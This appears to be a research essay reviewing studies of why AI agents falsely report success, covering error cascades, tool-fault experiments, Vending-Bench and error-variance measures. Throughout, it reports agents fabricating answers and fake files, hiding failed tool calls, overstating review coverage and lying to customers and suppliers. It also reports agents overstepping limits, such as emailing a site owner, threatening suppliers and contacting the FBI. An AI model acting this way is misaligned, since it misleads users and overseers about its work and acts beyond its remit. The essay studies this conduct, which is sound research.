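The reminder also worked when the disruption was repeated. With irrelevant text before every record, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in none when the true count followed the irrelevant text each time, and in 19 when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the true count. A single reminder was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one after their first counting error, five never returned to the true count, and four returned to it for a while but then lost it again. If coding agents behave similarly, one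 accurate error message may not be enough to correct an agent that has repeated a wrong assumption many times.

However, the model was small, and Serval's instructions required it to carry a count forward. A more capable model that reasons before answering might detect a jump of 10.

### When the record and the system disagree

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a test that was closer to coding work and used current models. The test used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the app's confirmation message was replaced with an error message and whether the change itself was undone. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over the job. The table gives the share of jobs completed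 correctly.

| Message in the agent's context | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Performance was 17 percentage points lower after a false success message than after a true failure message. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and in six of all eight, the value of a success message clearly depended on whether it was true. Several of these models belong to the generation trained to reason at length before acting, so written reasoning does not make an agent immune to a false record.

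After a false success message, though, the agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. They must often have discovered that something was missing, rather than simply believing the message. The two messages also differed in more than accuracy, since the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

The researchers created these mismatches themselves. All 72 successful database changes in their original AppWorld runs had taken effect. Mismatches arose without intervention in another benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, where agents fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared the job done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, and in 393 of these, about 37%, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved. The tool had saved the value, but the agent had chosen the wrong one and then apparently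 treated the confirmation as proof that this part of the job was finished.

Pakhomov and colleagues also found a limit to the benefits of trimming. They took 319 moments at which an agent had just saved a wrong value and measured what share of the next few entries the new model got right. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered this share from 50% to 44%, because the grid still held the wrong one. Leaving the mistake visible and adding a note with the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% when the note contained no information. Removing errors did no harm in the running-sum task because they existed only in the text, but when an error has changed a real system, the history may be the only place the agent can learn of it.

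### From a wrong action to a false report

Suppose a user asks an agent to move 20,000 customer addresses to a new table. The copying tool reaches a time limit and stops after 8,000, but returns its usual output. This is an unsignalled failure, in which the response looks normal although its content is missing, partial or corrupted. The agent concludes that the copy worked and points the application at the new table. It tests the page for customer number 12, whose address was copied, and the test passes. Later the context window fills up, and the surrounding program condenses the early steps to "addresses moved". At the end, the agent tells the user that all addresses are in the new table and that the page works.

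The report is false, and a more careful agent would have counted the rows before writing it. But a more honest agent would have written the same message, because the report agrees with everything in the agent's context.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation". Agents reuse early tables, code edits and guesses as if they were correct, and the result can be "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". As the work grows more complex, they increasingly patch the immediate problem instead of rechecking the assumption behind it. They also seem to be worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere, based on results from ReflecTool-Bench, a benchmark cited in *ReflectPO* (2026).

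A cascade of this kind can take only a few steps, as when Gemini CLI went from one failed command to a false completion message. The error rate does not have to rise along the way, because each later step can follow correctly from a false starting point.

Fabrications are harder to explain as accumulated errors, because missing a failure does not by itself lead an agent to invent a number. An agent might write placeholder data and later read it back as real, or it might lose coherence altogether. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a "meltdown" in which an agent goes from coherent but wrong behaviour to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool outputs. The study tries to detect this shift by measuring how varied the agent's sequence of tools is over a moving window of the session.

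### Repairs that make things worse

An agent with a false picture of the system will also attempt the wrong repairs. When these become repetitive, drastic or circular, they are degenerate recovery. The clearest examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated business in which models started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The models had to order stock by email, have a second agent load the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages.

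Many breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The model read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to load. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation continued to charge the daily fee, the model reported a financial crime to the FBI, then answered further prompts by insisting that "The business is dead". In another run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of using them. It made no working tool calls in the remaining 1,300 or so messages of the run. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery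 arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. It eventually noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Running out of memory does not seem to have caused these breakdowns. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day a model stopped selling and the average day its memory filled. Nine averages are too few to be conclusive, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. These results fit the view that errors matter more than length.

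However, an agent can attempt drastic repairs even without a false picture of the situation. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly received a 429 response, the standard code for too many requests, while trying to download a dataset. Although it had a plain statement of the problem from the start, the agent tried web archives and a third-party proxy, came across the site owner's résumé, and emailed the owner to ask for the file. The study found many runs with several such behaviours, sometimes including a misreport of the outcome. This tendency seemed to increase with model size and capability.

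### Coherent models still make false statements

The best models no longer break down when running a simulated vending business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the simulation, a run covers a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, "with no signs of performance degradation". GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515. Better tools for notes and reminders may have helped, but the improvement was already clear with Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models "don't struggle with this anymore".

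False statements continued after the breakdowns stopped. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 set a record profit partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) documents that all three of these later models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts.

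Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The company needs this rule because models "misremember prices all the time". Ordinary errors therefore persist even in coherent, profitable runs, as the error-cascade account requires. But the lies show that a model can write something false without being confused. They are weaker evidence about coding reports, since the models were told to maximise profit and were deceiving suppliers rather than the user who set the task.

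### Why honest errors might lean towards success

The main objection to the accumulated-errors explanation is that confusion alone should lead agents to understate their success as well as overstate it. If most false reports make the work look better than it is, anyone who blames accumulated errors has to explain why.

Coding agents may report failures as successes because success is usually the better guess. Suppose 95 out of 100 commands work and the agent can't tell from the output which ones did. If it always assumes success, it will be right 95 times, and all five of its mistakes will be claims that a failed command worked. This assumption is easy to make because many command-line tools print nothing when they succeed, so an empty response caused by a failure looks the same as success.

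The other answer is that a false belief in failure keeps the agent working, while a false belief in success lets it stop. Pakhomov and colleagues observed such retries in 40 tasks where the change added a row to a database. When the row had been added but the message reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. The retry left a duplicate, but the agent's belief that it had added the row would then be true. The experiment supports only the half of the argument about false beliefs in failure. Agents also often repeated the request after a false success message, so a false belief in success was not especially hard to correct.

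Vending-Bench offers a rough check, because the business has no natural end at which the agent declares success. The models made both optimistic and pessimistic mistakes. They first acted as if their goods had arrived when they hadn't, then as if a supplier had robbed them or the business was dead. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as if it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. This mix of mistakes is what we would expect if much of the bias towards claiming success comes from the point at which an agent stops. But these were also older models, and someone who blames training could reply that they had not yet learned to overstate their success.

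These answers apply when the agent's information is ambiguous or wrong, but they do not explain why an agent would receive a clear error message and report success in its next message, as happened with Greenblatt's setup script. A defender of the error-cascade account would have to argue that the agent overlooked or misunderstood the error.

### What the error-cascade account predicts

If accumulated errors cause false reports, an agent that meets one obstacle early and gets a clear error message should usually admit the failure. On the same task, false reports should become more common as unnoticed errors build up in the context. Length alone should matter much less, and a long session with an accurate record should end in an honest report. A fair test therefore has to vary errors and length separately, as Sinha and colleagues did.

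If accumulating errors cause misreports, an agent should report accurately when researchers add a correct description of the system just before its closing message. Serval's results suggest that researchers may have to repeat the correction, so a single ignored reminder would not refute this account. It would be much harder to reconcile the account with an agent that restated the true situation in its reasoning and still told the user that everything worked.

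If misreports come from accumulating errors, their direction should follow the evidence the agent receives. Agents that see false failure messages and cannot check or try again should falsely report failure about as often as agents that see false success messages falsely report success. A trained tendency to claim success would make false reports of success more common than false reports of failure.

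Finally, better information should help more than rewards for honesty. Training an agent to admit known failures would not change its report if it sincerely believes it moved every address. A tool that printed "8,000 of 20,000 rows copied" should prevent the false report, even with the same model. Training could still help by teaching the agent to count the rows before it stops, but the improvement would come from better checking, so false reports should fall only where the agent checks.

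## Do false reports follow long, failure-filled sessions?

If false reports come from accumulating errors, they should become more common as steps and failed attempts pile up. If they come from a trained tendency to claim success, an agent that meets an obstacle at step 3 should misreport about as often as one that meets the same obstacle at step 300.

### Hard tasks make long sessions

A higher rate of false reports in long sessions is weak evidence that length causes them, because hard tasks produce both long sessions and failures. For example, an agent might fail 5% of its easy tasks, which take about 20 steps, and 60% of its hard tasks, which take about 100. If it misreports a quarter of its failures regardless of session length, false reports will end 1.25% of the short sessions and 15% of the long ones. The rate is twelve times higher in the long sessions even though length has no effect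 on how often the agent misreports a failure.

Comparing the lengths of failed and successful runs can be misleading, as Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This second comparison holds the task constant but not the agent, and a better agent may read and test more before it stops. The study measured failure, not honesty, but the same problem applies to any comparison of false reports with session length.

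Looking only at failed sessions would remove the difference in failure rates, but not the other differences between hard and easy jobs. Hard jobs are often also vaguely specified and difficult to check, and if overselling is a trained tendency, it should be most common under those conditions.

A long session can also be a symptom of another problem. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a terminal, reports a case in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history failed because of a wrong setting. The agents kept only a short fragment of what they had done and repeated finished work, so the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. The lost history caused the extra length, which a count of turns alone would not reveal.

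### Breaking tools on purpose

A better approach is to take a fixed set of tasks and make something go wrong in them. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) did this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. In their test environment, agents had a real file system whose permissions the operating system enforced, along with small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks needed two to seven tool calls and had an alternative route to the right answer.

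The researchers made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a locked database, a refused permission or a query that returned only some of its rows. Three of the faults cleared on a retry half the time, and the other six persisted. Four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with every fault that applied to it, which produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

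Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the final answers with the known correct ones. It judged 45.6% correct, 37.1% honest failures and 17.3% fabrications, a broad category that covers any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the true figure was $48,750. The agent had added up the rows it received, so this may have been a sincere mistake.

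Kaynar and colleagues considered whether an agent makes something up after retrying a failing call and filling its context with misleading material. The table groups the outcomes under the six persistent faults by how often the agent retried the same visibly failing call.

| Retries | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
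| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

If repeated failure led agents to invent answers, fabrication should rise with the number of retries. It falls from 20.7% to 7.0%.

The researchers propose a mechanism they call "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In 609 runs, a tool returned partial or corrupted data as if nothing were wrong. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of them, or 91%, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. These false answers did not follow a long series of failed attempts, because the agents never noticed a problem.

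### How much the retry figures prove

Part of the fall in the table comes from runs in which a tool returned only half the rows of data. These runs have no visibly failing call to retry, so they land in the top row whatever the agent does, and they have some of the highest fabrication rates. By a rough calculation from the published figures, removing them would lower the top row from 20.7% to about 15%. When a tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. So there is little evidence that retrying makes an agent more honest. But fabrication did not increase with retries, as it would if agents retried, got confused and invented answers.

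The 82.2% rate of honest failure after three or more retries also needs careful interpretation, because the graders counted a run as an honest failure if the agent gave no answer. Each agent had only 20 steps, so one that used them on retries could run out before it reported anything, true or false.

The researchers also didn't control how often an agent retried. An agent that recognises a problem is probably more likely both to retry and to admit failure, in which case retries would be correlated with honesty without causing it. Randomly assigning some agents to a longer series of failures would settle this.

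The 20-step limit matters most for the error-cascade account. The agents took 11 steps on average, while a long coding session can run to hundreds of commands, so the study can't show what happens in sessions that long. Its agents were also not the strongest available in 2026, and their fabrication rates varied. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs and the other three in 19% to 26%.

Silent ingestion is therefore evidence against accumulation but not against error as a cause, since one unnoticed fault can be enough to produce a false report, as in the Gemini CLI case. Fabrications after an outright refusal fit the trained-tendency account better, because the agent had met a single obstacle and had the refusal message in its context. Even some of these may be honest mistakes, since an agent that took another route and got the wrong number would also count as fabricating.

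### Without written reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that had to act without first writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, because the agents gave false answers in runs where they would otherwise have admitted failure. Fabrication increased in every model and with every type of fault, and the increase was large for partial results, from 38% to 52%.

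The researchers' explanation is that writing out its reasoning gives the agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete before using it. This fits the view that false reports come from unnoticed errors. It fits badly with the idea that agents use their reasoning to plan a deception, since removing the reasoning should then have reduced fabrication. But the result is also consistent with a trained habit of claiming success, which would need no planning and which written reasoning might keep in check.

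### When agents start to fake success

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by seven models in three different agent programs. Half of these runs lasted 27 steps or more. Annotators marked the error that decided each run's outcome and a later point, called lock-in, after which the agent never recovered. Agents faked success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in. The paper concludes that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure, not a cause of it.

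This links false reports to failure, but not to a long series of failures. The decisive error came at step 7 in the median run, and half the runs were locked into failure by about step 12. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23.

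The timing may also follow partly from how the annotators defined lock-in. They marked the lock-in step in hindsight, and an agent that starts to fake a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one. Faking success may therefore lock in many of these runs, which would explain why the median fabrication began exactly at the lock-in step.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what the agents mostly did after lock-in. Those that kept repairing the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 more steps, those that repeated the same failed approach for 17, and those that mainly fabricated evidence for 8. As in the tool-fault experiment, the agents that struggled longest were not the typical fabricators. However, the groups overlap, since 41% of the runs with fabrication also contained some other unproductive behaviour. Faking a result is also a quick way to end a session, which could explain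 why the fabricators' runs were shorter.

Fabrication after failure is consistent with both accounts. An agent with a trained tendency to claim success has no reason to fake anything until it can't succeed honestly. A rise in fabrication with each further failure on the same task would support the error-cascade account, but neither study found one.

### False reports on simple jobs

If false reports arise only after long sessions full of failures, they should be rare when an agent has one easy task and one obstacle. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* tested 11 models on 200 tasks of this kind. The agent had to either read a file and answer a question about it, or find a document online, save it and then use it. The researchers had broken the necessary tool, supplied the wrong file or asked for a document that did not exist.

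False reports were common. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the document did not exist, they created a fake version on the user's disk in 45% of cases, without any indication that it was fake. GPT-5 also wrote such files but labelled them, so its rate was zero. Some logs clearly show that the agent had noticed the information was missing. In one, the search for a drug's dose was recorded as "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific number.

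In the worst cases, when the original plan failed, the agent wrote a synthetic report, saved it under the name the user had asked for, read it back and cited it as the source of its analysis. Because the file now existed and had the expected contents, later steps could be consistent with it and still be based on fabricated data. The fake entries in Lemkin's database may have had the same effect. Errors do build on each other within such a session, but the first is an invention rather than an unnoticed mistake, so a trained tendency could explain the invention and ordinary error the later steps.

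These jobs are good evidence that false reports can occur without a long history. Because the researchers made every job impossible as stated, the results are a poor guide to how often such reports occur in normal use. Many instructions also required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left agents little room to admit failure. Without the format requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the two other models compared. These design choices may explain much of the gap between these results and those of Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated after about 15% of permission errors.

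One variation comes close to testing the effect of length. The researchers removed the second half of the download jobs, so the agent only had to fetch the document. Agents then hid the failed download less often, by 2.5 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because they had nothing else to report. But the share that made up a file did not fall in any of the three models, and it rose by 5 or 6 points in two of them.

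The study offers two possible reasons for the behaviour, each fitting a different account. Training may reward answers that look helpful and complete. Tool failures may also reach the agent as brief lines of text that it treats as minor glitches.

False reports also occur without sabotage. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from ordinary sessions in the SWE-chat dataset and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This rate is far above Transluce's 1.8% for severe overselling in the same dataset, mainly because Yang and He's team counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, however minor or sincere.

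In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded, many of the false claims were about work that had largely gone well. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another created four to-do files in a folder that already held six, and told the user that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. This miscount did not follow a series of errors, and it did not make the work look more successful. Agents sometimes simply miscount, so false reports in clean sessions are not enough to establish a trained tendency to claim success.

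### Late in the context window

The best evidence for an effect of length comes from Greenblatt's experience with Anthropic's models. In the Redwood Research essay, he reports that Opus 4.5 typically began to stop early and oversell its work near the end of its context window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and sometimes earlier if it had already done a lot of work. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens, and these problems tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000. He attributes most of the improvement between the two models to the larger window. The problems started at different token counts in the two models, and also at different shares of the window.

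One reading is that the agent degrades as the session grows, so that it loses track of the job, leaves parts out without noticing and sincerely reports that it has finished. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured a decline of this sort in nine models on artificial tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The number of dependent steps seemed to matter more than the amount of text, since success fell faster when the models could see less of the history. But most of these models were small or old, the tasks had at most 32 steps, and the study did not measure whether the agents were honest about their answers.

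Degradation also doesn't easily explain why an agent that had just claimed to be finished would readily admit that it wasn't when Greenblatt asked. The question added almost nothing to the context except a reason to check. If the agent could answer correctly then, the information was still available when it wrote the false report, although it may not have checked it.

Greenblatt himself offers the other reading, that training taught the models to finish before they ran out of context. He suggests that some of the programs used in training may have been unable to condense a full context, so an attempt that reached the limit failed.

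An Anthropic engineering post on long-running coding agents distinguishes the loss of coherence as the context window fills from "context anxiety", in which a model starts wrapping up its work as it nears its perceived context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that condensing its history was not enough, and the engineers had to start a new agent with an empty window and a handover note. If the amount of text had been the problem, condensing it should have helped more, although a summary can also carry forward the agent's earlier mistakes.

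According to the post, Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's account of the same model. The accounts may differ because Anthropic's agents built web applications that a second agent could open and test, while Greenblatt's tasks were often vaguer and harder to check.

A model can also act as if it is short of space when it is not. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, the model gave up and wrote that the solution would be too long. Models that raised this concern in their output overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the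 others underestimated them by 19%. Further training on worked solutions without such concerns cut the behaviour by more than half.

The models gave up on these single puzzles without a long history, so accumulated errors were not the cause. The extra training worked, which suggests that giving up was more a habit than a limit on ability. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) provides similar evidence. When models could choose when to condense their history and were not told to wait, Claude Opus first did so at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. The study notes that many models are trained to keep their context short.

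A learned drive to finish thus explains early stopping better than degradation does, but it doesn't explain the false report. The models in the puzzle experiment said openly that they were giving up, and an agent rushing to finish could also write that it had run short of space and left two parts undone. Greenblatt remarks that Opus 4.5 never mentioned having rushed. A trained reluctance to admit failure is one possible explanation for this omission.

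If that is right, the late timing does not count against the trained-tendency account, because training could have taught the models both when to stop and what to say. But the account is then harder to test, since early and late false reports would both fit it. Researchers could distinguish a learned drive from degradation by changing only the context limit the agent is told it has. If an agent with 150,000 tokens of history reports honestly when told its window holds a million, but overstates its work when told it holds 160,000, the history cannot be the cause, because it is the same in both cases.

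## Do false reports recur across sessions and models?

Researchers can also test the two explanations by having the agent repeat the task in a new session, though this gives only limited evidence. If training caused the false reports, they should recur, and they should also appear in other models with similar training. A false report that grew out of a chance mistake should disappear, because the mistake probably won't happen again at the same point. The evidence is limited because a trained tendency that rarely shows itself may not reappear in every session, while a task that leads agents into the same mistake each time can produce recurring false reports without any such tendency.

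### Systematic and erratic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models fail, to find out whether AI systems go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. One of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had proposed the "hot mess" idea in a blog post with a small survey, in which people judged more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. The 2026 paper cites Fortune's report on the Replit deletion as an example of a failure that seems random. A single incident can't show that a failure is random, because that requires running the same job many times.

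Repeating a job is informative because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different sessions. If each session ends in an outcome that can be scored as a number, the errors have two parts. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the outcomes around their own average. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance

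A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much has only bias. One that shows 50 grams too much half the time and 50 grams too little the other half has only variance, because its readings are right on average. Both have a mean squared error of 2,500 square grams.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over a set of tasks and divide it by the total error. They call the result error-incoherence, though an earlier abstract called it "incoherence". The value is 0 if a model fails the same way every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

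### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Each model answered the same questions at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, questions about safety-related attitudes such as a model's view of being disconnected, and real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the researchers recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed in each run.

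As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust result in their blog post. Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the errors in the longer runs, although those runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

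Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent errors were. As the Qwen3 models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal before they could reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but an agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

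The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They also suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, which resembles the error-cascade account. But they did not measure whether the models reported their work truthfully.

The researchers also make an exception for bias that comes from a training objective that differs from what the developers wanted. They believe that such bias played no meaningful role in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate where training objectives are poorly specified. An agent that claims success because graders rewarded such claims has this kind of bias, so the paper's main results can't count against the trained-tendency explanation.

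### Objections and replies

The main published criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent if its bias is even smaller than its variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but still thought it safer for errors to consist mostly of variance, because a model that pursued an unintended goal would then not pursue the same one in every session.

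The critic also accused the researchers of selective reporting, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of their comparisons. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the paper's claim is only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. He conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were "sloppy" and revised it.

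A third complaint was that the paper leaves out models that deceive deliberately. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would show up as bias, because such a model would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. This is true only of a model that deceives most of the time. A good poker player bluffs on only some hands, and much of that strategy would count as noise under the paper's measure.

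Long runs on the same question may disagree more often than short ones for a reason that doesn't involve the models. A long argument can be made to support any of the possible answers, while a short one may support only one or two.

One of the researchers later suggested a narrower name for the measure, "cross-sample error-consistency", and distinguished it from whether the errors within one transcript are related. In an error cascade, each wrong step follows from the one before, so the errors within a transcript can be closely related. They can still vary widely between attempts, because the first mistake may fall in a different place each time the agent does the job.

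### Why a stable 10% tendency counts as 90% variance

Suppose a model ends a job with a false report with probability q, independently in each run. Score a false report as 1 and a true one as 0, so that the correct value is always 0. The squared error is 1 in a fraction q of the runs and 0 in the others, so it averages q. The average outcome is also q, which makes the squared bias q². The rest is variance:

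q = q² + q(1 − q)

Variance makes up a fraction 1 − q of the total error, q. If q is 0.1, the error of 0.1 consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance. A model with a perfectly stable tendency to misreport one job in ten therefore scores as 90% incoherent.

The formula for coding tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* gives the same answer. It scores a passed unit test as 1 and a failed one as 0, with 1 as the target. If honesty is treated as a single test that an agent passes in 27 of 30 runs, the average score is 0.9. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and the variance is (27 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/30 = 0.09.

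The researchers also divide the error in three other ways. The Brier score applies squared error to the probabilities of all the possible answers. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This method averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which pulls the average almost entirely towards the more common outcome. The 0/1 method takes the most common outcome as the model's systematic behaviour. The table applies all four methods to a model that gives a definite true or false report in each run.

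| Method | False reports in 10% of runs | False reports in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-test formula | 90% variance | 10% variance |
| Brier score | 90% variance | 10% variance |
| KL divergence | about 100% variance | about 11% variance |
| 0/1 error | no bias | full bias |

The last row has no percentages because the researchers don't calculate a variance share for 0/1 error, whose parts can't simply be added across questions. All four methods classify a rare tendency as mostly or entirely noise and a frequent one as mostly systematic error. If training reduced a model's false reports from 90% of runs to 10%, the measure would show the model becoming much less coherent.

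Under the formula, if the chance of an error is the same on every task, raising that chance lowers the share of error that comes from variance. So the fact that models make more mistakes on harder tasks can't by itself explain why Hägele and colleagues found that share rising in their hot mess results. The rise must have another source, such as errors that are spread over many questions instead of concentrated on a few that the model always gets wrong.

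### Running the same task again

Two models can misreport equally often but behave very differently. Suppose that, on a set of 100 tasks, Model A has a 10% chance of misreporting each time it does any task, while Model B always misreports on ten of the tasks and never on the other 90. If each model does every task once, Model A produces about ten false reports and Model B exactly ten. Researchers could not use these results to tell the models apart, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not help.

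Now the researchers repeat only the tasks that ended in a false report. Model A misreports again on about one of its ten, and Model B on all ten. If they run every task five times, Model A misreports at least once on about 41 tasks, but almost never in all five runs of the same task. Model B misreports in every run of its ten tasks and never on the rest. Variance makes up 90% of the error for Model A and none of it for Model B.

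This gives the measure a plain meaning. If qᵢ is the chance of a false report on task i, the variance share is

1 − Σqᵢ² / Σqᵢ

The fraction is the chance that a model that misreported on a task will misreport again in a fresh run of that task, and the variance share is the chance that it won't.

Repeated runs can distinguish the two patterns but don't show what causes either one. Model A may have a weak trained habit that any task can trigger, or it may make random errors. Model B may have learned to claim success whenever it can't complete a task, or the ten tasks may use tools that fail without an error message.

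### Twenty runs of the same review

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five large reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and had each model do each job 20 times. No tools were broken, and all the files fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers used the tool calls to work out whether any text from each file had reached the agent, then looked at how the agent described its coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

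Agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it had missed files. Every model gave such misleading reports, at rates from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the two model families where the researchers checked, the more capable models did so no less often.

However, the models misled in different ways. In its incomplete reviews, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage 73.6% of the time and didn't mention the gap 1.9% of the time. For Grok-4.6, the figures were 9.8% and 65.9%. By the formula above, variance can make up at most 4% of the error for GPT-5.6-luna's misleading reports and at most 90% for Grok's explicit false claims. These are upper limits because differences between jobs lower the share, and Smyth and colleagues found that rates varied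 strongly from job to job.

They designed the jobs to require thorough reading, mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results show that a suitable job can lead any of these models to produce misleading reports, but not how often users should expect them.

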